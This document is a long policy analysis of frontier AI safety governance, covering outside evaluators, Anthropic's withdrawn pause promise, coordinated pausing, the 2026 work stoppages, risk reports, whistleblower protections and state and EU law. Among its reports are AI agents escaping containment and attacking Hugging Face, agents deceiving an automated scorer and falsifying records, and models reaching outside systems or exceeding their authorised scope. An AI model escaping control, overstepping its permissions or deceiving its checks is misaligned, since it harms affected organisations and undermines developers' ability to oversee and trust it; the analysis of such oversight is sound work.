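METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models, and they let it use their products without charging it for all the computing. METR says this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, which should protect it from financial pressure but doesn't give it access to companies' secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

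METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer it depends on. METR published a damaging review in May, and within months Anthropic gave it deeper access. The Hugging Face investigation is less reassuring, because the hope of future invitations influenced some of METR's wording and redactions.

There are also few evaluators to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Anthropic's rules could exclude such people from reviewing its reports, depending on the relationship and the company. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, doubts that anyone with enough expertise will have had no contact with the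 companies during their career. Strict rules on independence may therefore favour large consulting firms with few personal ties to AI researchers, even if those firms know less about AI and have bigger commercial conflicts of interest.

The shortage also affects the quality of the work. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the evaluators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Universities and government bodies could supply more people, as Anka Reuel of Stanford suggests, but they would need time to learn how these companies work.

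Companies worry that evaluators will leak their secrets or take them to a rival. The worry is reasonable, especially since METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But OpenAI's summer pilot shows that a company can let evaluators see information while stopping them from taking it away. Escorts and company-owned devices address the fear of theft more directly than a list of approved employees.

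Weak tests are harder to fix, because outsiders can't prove that a model is aligned any better than the developer can. NPR quotes Reuel's view that researchers can't yet evaluate even simple AI systems effectively. This is a good reason to distrust any certification that a model is safe, whoever issues it. The problem matters less for an audit of practices, since an evaluator can discover that staff ignored an alarm without knowing how to measure alignment.

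## When to stop, and whether to stop alone

A developer whose safeguards aren't ready can hold back a release, suspend a training run, or stop its own staff from using a model. In a halting commitment, the developer states in advance when it will take these steps and what has to change before work resumes. Without such a commitment, it can respond to a crossed threshold by promising improvements and carrying on. But a company that stops may fall behind rivals that made no such promise, so most of the debate has been about whether any company should promise to stop alone.

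In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first safety framework, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, defended such frameworks as a better kind of pause. He argued that people who call for a general pause seldom explain what would end it, whereas a company's framework can specify what result stops work and what evidence lets it restart. Simeon Campos of SaferAI replied the same month that the frameworks skipped the basics of risk management. In his view, companies hadn't said how much risk they would accept or estimated how likely the harms were, so they could decide later what was safe enough to continue.

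Hubinger's defence depends on companies keeping the promise when it becomes expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language in version 3.0 because, it said, the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

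The old promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, describes how it changed. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

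Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, argues that the old promise distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He says he felt the pressure himself, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. The promise also required protections, such as security against the strongest states, that he saw no way to build in time without pausing, possibly for years.

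Karnofsky also argues that a company that paused while the evidence of risk was unclear would look alarmist and would mainly help its competitors raise money and hire. He expects the evidence to stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a great deal of research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

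These are good reasons to doubt that a lone pause would persuade anyone, but weaker reasons to carry on. Because proof of a danger may come too late, developers are asked to add safeguards when they can't rule the danger out. A company should also be more candid if it isn't penalized for admitting a danger, but the admission then obliges it to do less.

Williams and Freund similarly argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They say a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting Anthropic's new reports and safety goals. They argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

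They still came to support the change, after a negative first reaction. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. That seems right if the only possible promise was an open-ended one. But Anthropic could also have promised to stop for a limited time, which would have been a much smaller sacrifice.

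### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances. An appendix to the July 2026 version of its policy covers three scenarios. In the first two, a "highly capable" model means one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
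| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

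The appendix contains no promise for the situation that prompted the change, in which a careless rival is close behind, or for the more common one in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm.

The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. A model that could replace scarce experts in designing a new biological weapon would not trigger either promise to delay unless it could also automate AI research. Even if Anthropic agreed with Ajeya Cotra that its models had already crossed the research threshold, it would need clear evidence that OpenAI was not about to cross it too, and such evidence would be hard to find.

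In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company is free to pause, but outsiders can't hold it to doing so.

### A small model of stopping alone

Invented numbers can illustrate Anthropic's argument, which is about quantities. Suppose that over the next year a company's own models carry a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and everyone else's carry 5 percent, and that the risks are small enough to add. If the company pauses for the year, its 2 percent disappears, but the risk from the others rises because they gain its customers, staff and influence. Pausing helps only if it removes more risk than it adds elsewhere, so in this example the others' risk must rise by less than 2 percentage points.

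| | Company's own risk | Risk from others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Pause, and others become slightly more dangerous | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Pause, and others become much more dangerous | 0 | 8% | 8% |

Anthropic's reasoning shows that *d* exists, but the argument against pausing requires *d* to be larger than *r*. For misuse, we can estimate roughly how much more harmful rivals' models would have to be. Suppose a share *s* of the dangerous use moves to rivals during the pause, and each dangerous use does *k* times as much harm there. Then *d* = *s* × *k* × *r*, and the pause helps if *s* × *k* is below 1. If half the dangerous use moves, rivals' models have to be more than twice as harmful per use for the pause to do more harm than good. If 90 percent moves, they only have to be about 11 percent more harmful.

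Some of this is measurable. When Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models in 2026, its customers either switched to a competitor or waited, and the share that switched would give a first estimate for ordinary use. Attackers may behave differently, but an outside evaluator could estimate *k* by attacking every company's safeguards with the same methods and budget. For the dangers of automated research, it would help to know whether rivals trained larger models, hired faster or released earlier because the leader had stopped, and how much of the leader's safety research depended on having the newest model.

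A leader that pauses for less time than others need to catch up remains the leader, so *d* should be small at first and grow with each month of the pause. The benefit depends on how the company uses the time, because its own risk returns when it restarts unless it has fixed something.

The model leaves out politics and bargaining, which could matter more than anything it includes. A pause by a leading company might persuade a government to regulate everyone, and *d* could then be negative. Karnofsky thinks a pause is at least as likely to have the opposite effect, because the company winning a race is the most credible one to propose a draw. A company that has already stopped also has less to offer in exchange for a rival's agreement to stop.

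It also leaves out what happens when every company reasons this way. Suppose three companies each pose a 2 percent risk, and each correctly believes that pausing alone would add 3 percentage points of risk elsewhere. None of them pauses, and the total stays at 6 percent, although stopping together would remove nearly all of it. Karnofsky rejects this picture because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat any pause as an opportunity. Each company also makes these estimates itself and has a commercial interest in finding that its own risk is small and its rivals are reckless.

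### Clauses about rivals

Under several frameworks, a company compares itself with competitors when deciding whether to proceed. If its marginal risk looks low compared with theirs, it can accept a level of absolute risk that it would otherwise reject.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause of this kind, under which it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its earlier policy ruled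 out releasing anything above medium risk.

Google DeepMind's looser comparison with other public models applies when it judges an external release.

Anthropic's rules apply when it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small. It must then explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits justify continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This procedure is stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic makes no equivalent of OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival.

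Such clauses could lower standards step by step. To use invented numbers again, suppose two careful companies block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 80 percent. Attackers will go to the third, so each careful company can argue that blocking only 85 percent would add almost nothing to the total risk. It would still be more protective than the third company, but it would miss 15 dangerous requests in 100 instead of one. If the third company then drops to 60 percent, the others can make the same argument.

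Each step may be reasonable on its own, which makes the clauses hard to object to. But if the third company later fixes its model, or a government forces the company to withdraw it, attackers would find every other company's safeguards weaker than before. A company could avoid this by using the clause only to release a model sooner, and never to weaken safeguards it already has. Anthropic comes close to this for known chemical and biological weapons, where it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever others do.

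### The stops of 2026

The debate about pausing alone was mostly hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks | Two weeks |
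| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Followed its disclosure in July that Claude had gained access to outside organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training got limited internet access on 20 September | 11 days |
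| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved; OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date on which the company's largest run resumed. Anthropic described its halt in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

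OpenAI's August stop extended beyond training to work in its research clusters in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, Help Net Security reports. The company then restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each job before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure environments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that these measures "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

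OpenAI set no date for restarting jobs that didn't meet its new requirements; they could restart only once they did. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. Hubinger had this sort of rule in mind, except that OpenAI wrote its requirements after the incident.

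The published frameworks required little of this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models classified as Critical. In August the company hadn't classified Astra at that level, so on a strict reading the rule didn't apply. By 20 September it had, and a failure of containment was good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate for a Critical model. The September stop is the easiest to derive from the framework, although the framework left OpenAI to judge what was adequate.

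The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. OpenAI's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but the reported problem was this model's behaviour. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that a model with powerful hacking abilities lacks adequate safeguards if it exceeds its instructions, but no published threshold identified that behaviour as a reason to stop. Anthropic's policy didn't require Anthropic to halt, because the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and the halt didn't fit any of the three scenarios about competitors.

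So the companies stopped mainly because something had gone wrong, or because they used discretion their frameworks allowed. This is some evidence against the view that no developer will ever stop alone, but weak evidence about the long pauses Karnofsky had in mind, which could last years. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it resumed its largest run, and a few weeks' delay does not seem to have let another developer take the lead. OpenAI did complain of a competitive disadvantage after the September stop, but it gave no figures that would let an outsider estimate *d*.

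The stops also suggest that developers could realistically commit to suspending the affected work after any serious containment failure, for a minimum period and until an outside evaluator has examined the cause. This is roughly what OpenAI has already done, but a commitment would leave a developer less room to decide otherwise next time.

### Stopping together

For a longer pause, the obvious way to reduce *d* is to have the rivals stop too. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme with five steps:

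- Developers, or others on their behalf, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
- When a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer pauses further work on it.
- The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
- Researchers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
- Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

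The third step distinguishes this from an ordinary halting commitment. If one company's model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, a rival with a similar model would have to stop even if its own tests had found nothing. No company could then gain by being the last to discover the problem. But someone has to decide which models are similar, and every rival would learn from the notice that the capability is within reach. A company might also test less thoroughly if one bad result could halt the whole industry, including its partners and other companies its investors have backed.

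The scheme also raises a legal problem in the United States. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who agree to limit their output usually break the Sherman Act, whatever their reasons. A joint pause closely resembles such an agreement. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as one. The Supreme Court once refused to let an association of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public.

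The legal risk depends on how developers set up the scheme. If each one decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement carries the most risk. The risk is intermediate if each company contracts separately with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the legal risk, but he saw no sign of one coming.

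Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind in June 2026. According to Felstead, it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. These requirements are sensible, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic will have to slow down or pause soon.

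### Pacing the frontier

In September, leaders of AI companies began to argue about the idea publicly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at an OpenAI staff meeting. In his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei argued for slowing down because he thought AI was improving faster than anyone could make it safe. He cited early signs of AI improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face.

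Alberto summarises Amodei's three steps in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Then developers in the United States and other democracies would coordinate their pace. Eventually there would be some international coordination that included China. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support.

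According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei asked for antitrust waivers, while Altman said companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Altman is right about evaluators and safety cases, which each company can adopt separately, but Felstead's analysis supports Amodei on an agreed pause.

The sharpest objection came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now chairs the president's council on science and technology. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he tells OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead and slow down, since they set the frontier. He suspects that they want to avoid liability for a damaging cyberattack, and says that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. Michael Burry, an investor quoted in Asianet Newsable's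 *Slow Down AI?*, thinks the call to slow down serves established companies that fear new competition.

Burry's suspicion fits rules imposed on everyone better than a voluntary slowdown by the leaders, which would help their competitors catch up. Sacks has a stronger point. If two companies really are ahead of everyone else, they can slow down for as long as their lead lasts without letting a less careful developer take the lead. On AISI's simulated network attack, the best open-weight model was three to five months behind the first closed models. If that is typical, OpenAI and Anthropic could stop together for a few months, though each would have to trust the other or risk an antitrust case by making a formal agreement.

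Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. So a company can delay a model without a common rule, but outsiders can't tell whether Meta's standard for doing so resembles OpenAI's. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went slightly further and said alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling" as Meta gets closer to the frontier.

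President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he warned against giving up the American lead over China. Sacks also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back the country's AI development. These objections are strongest against a long pause and much weaker against one shorter than the American lead.

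Many of the essay's supporters may not have endorsed a pause. Altman said that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", and that development should go more slowly than it could because safety cases and monitoring are expensive. Pacing is harder to verify than a pause, because an outsider can check whether a company has stopped a training run but cannot know how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

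## Public reports, internal checks and the law

A safety commitment constrains a developer only if someone can discover a breach and act on it. The public relies mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. Employees know more, but they may lose their jobs or shares if they speak out. Officials can demand evidence, but they need a law to enforce.

### System cards, risk reports and roadmaps

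A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards it has. It covers one model at one point in time, so readers can't learn from it whether the developer later weakened a safeguard. It also leaves out models that only staff use.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to fill these gaps. Each one covers all the company's public models, plus any internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. The information can be at most 30 days old at publication. Under Anthropic's policy, a report has to include:

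- the ways in which the models might cause a catastrophe, and how the company chose which ones to assess
- test results and other evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour
- the safeguards in place, and how well they work
- the risk that remains after those safeguards, and whether the benefits justify it
- departures from what the previous report described, decisions since then to use riskier models internally, and any missed safety goals.

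The last item does the most to hold the company to its word. If Anthropic describes its monitoring in one report and then cuts it back, it has to disclose this in the next report, though that may not come for six months.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see it only afterwards. The company may redact material to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, privacy or public safety, or for other reasons it doesn't list. It discloses every redaction and tries to give a brief reason for each.

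At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions. Both groups can compare their version with the public one and object if the redactions make the public version misleading. This is a good check, provided employees can object safely.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It says it will grade itself against these public goals, but that they are "not hard commitments". It will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

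In April 2026, less than two months after introducing the roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changing the way it keeps user data could improve its safeguards. A company could do both without making any model safer. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which should be harder to meet without real progress.

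Anthropic has also reported its own breaches. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that none of this had created much risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, since hurried tests are often poor, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else to agree to the change or to its judgment of the risk.

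### Checks inside the company

People who want developers to police themselves better usually propose some combination of a named officer, an active board, internal audit, channels for reporting breaches, and contracts that leave staff free to speak.

Naming an officer makes it clear who has to answer for a failure. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of breaches. This gives one person a lot of power, and the officer may receive a complaint about a release he or she approved. Anthropic therefore lets staff report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

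A board can overrule or dismiss executives who put a launch ahead of safety, but it depends on them for information. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to remove him, but he was back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reported breaches, including ones the company couldn't substantiate. The company must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

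Internal auditors could give a board information that doesn't come from the managers it is supposed to oversee. They would need to report directly to the board and have no part in building or selling models. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't specify who does the review or who receives the results.

Reporting channels matter because staff often notice a problem first. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. In such a case, a reporting channel is unlikely to help if it leads only to the executives who pushed for faster testing.

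The demand for contracts that don't silence staff comes from events at OpenAI in May 2024. Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the employees who refused. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not enforce the clauses.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are too narrow because they focus on illegal acts, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The letter asked companies to:

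- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not punish critics by withholding shares they have earned
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- allow open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

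Companies have the most reason to resist the last request, because an employee who is wrong about a danger could publish valuable secrets or details that help an attacker. A channel to a regulator would reduce this problem, since an employee who distrusts the company could report the concern there before going to the press.

Anthropic's policy now meets most of the first request. The company won't use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and it won't forbid them to disclose that such a clause exists. It also accepts anonymous reports and promises to protect the people who make them. But the policy provides only internal recipients for these reports, and it includes no promise about confidential disclosures.

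### How well companies kept an earlier promise

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their systems can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to assess the public evidence that each company kept its commitments.

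The companies scored just over half the available points on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that kept a promise without disclosing it got the same score as one that ignored it. This probably affects the security scores most, because a company has good reason not to tell thieves how it protects its weights. A zero for security is therefore weak evidence that the weights were exposed. It is better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they were protected, which is also a problem for a scheme that depends on public pressure. Confidential inspection by an auditor who publishes only a verdict would suit the security commitment better than secrecy or full disclosure.

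### What the law requires

American states have since made some of these practices compulsory, and the EU has its own rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that all the schemes it covers require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them.

| Rules | Dates | Models covered, by training computation | Evaluation by outsiders |
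|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Independent audit every year |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations, or smaller models that regulators designate | The act doesn't require it; the code does, with exceptions |

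The other two states modelled their laws on California's. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must publish a framework covering its thresholds, safeguards and use of recognised standards, and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risk from internal use every three months, although the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the company can set another reasonable schedule.

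California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York gives them 72 hours. Under the EU code, the deadline depends on the kind of harm.

The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, so the regulator may learn a lot that the public doesn't.

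Illinois went furthest of the three states by requiring audits. California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it before their bills became law. CSIS observes that modest bills that mirror what companies already do have passed, while the most demanding have failed. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, so at least one large developer now accepts audits that also apply to its rivals.

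### What counts as a catastrophe

The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A California State Assembly analysis lists some exemptions that legislators added late, including for information already public in much the same form and for losses in share value.

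The EU's definition is broader and includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. It can therefore cover damage that builds up slowly, which California's definition excludes because no single incident is large enough.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the American wording leaves out. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A model's deception of its developer to subvert safety controls can also count. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, and METR found falsified entries in their records, but OpenAI could argue that a scorer isn't a safety control. According to the Assembly's analysis, late changes limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but officials could learn a great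 deal from an attack in which hundreds of agents escaped and, by luck, nobody was hurt.

American penalties are small compared with the EU's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

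SB 53 also forbids retaliation against some employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices colleagues ignoring an alarm may have to rely on more general laws. CSIS finds no whistleblower protection in New York's act.

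### The reward for a vague promise

California lets each company write its own framework and requires the company to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that officials may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public unprotected if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

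However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one developer writes that an outside firm will test its security before every release, and another writes that it will carry out "appropriate security testing". If both release a model without an outside test, the second is no safer than the first, but only the first has clearly violated its framework, so a lawyer would advise both to use the second wording.

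A hypothetical example shows why the fines don't correct this. Suppose a framework contains ten specific promises, and the company has a 10 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year. It will break one a year on average. If the state detects one breach in five and always imposes the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $200,000 a year. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about three and a half hours, so the fine is no reason to keep a promise that would delay an important release. But vague promises are easy to write, so even a small fine, with the bad publicity it brings, is a reason to prefer them to specific ones.

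The law sets some minimum by listing topics a framework must cover and penalising materially false statements about compliance, but a company can still cover every topic in general terms and say nothing false. The Carnegie report names the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California has to make early, and expects such choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The level of detail seems more important than the size of the fines. If officials insisted on a named test for each threshold and a measurable result for each safeguard, a commitment to "appropriate security testing" would no longer be enough.

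A company can also put its legal duties in one document and its more ambitious plans in another. Anthropic writes that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, partly because it defines catastrophic risk differently from the law. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to match the requirements of the three states and keeps its Preparedness Framework separate. The promises that outsiders care about most may therefore end up in the document that a state can't enforce, though there are sensible reasons for separating the two.

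Even precise commitments need to be checked. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. Annual audits in Illinois should help with verification, but they won't help much with vagueness, because an auditor who measures a company against a loose framework will find few breaches.

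In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would change the basis of the Californian law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and release. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, CSIS had concluded that shutdown powers had lost support, since none of the newer state bills it examined included them.

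A legal baseline would remove much of the benefit of writing vague commitments, because a company couldn't use loose wording to do less than the baseline requires. It would also bring back the risk that officials choose the wrong rule, which is a reason to start with basics such as isolation tests before agentic training and an outside security review.

Congress has passed no comparable law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has updated the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create a federal minimum and add self-improving AI to the list of catastrophic risks.

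### The pledges of late 2026

In late 2026, companies also signed two sets of promises that no law enforces. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises conferences, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland.

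| | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI |
| Content | Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, a team with the power to apply them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee | Ten principles, including rigorous tests for capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, human responsibility for the gravest decisions, and a fair distribution of benefits |
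| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Penalty for a breach | None announced | None announced |

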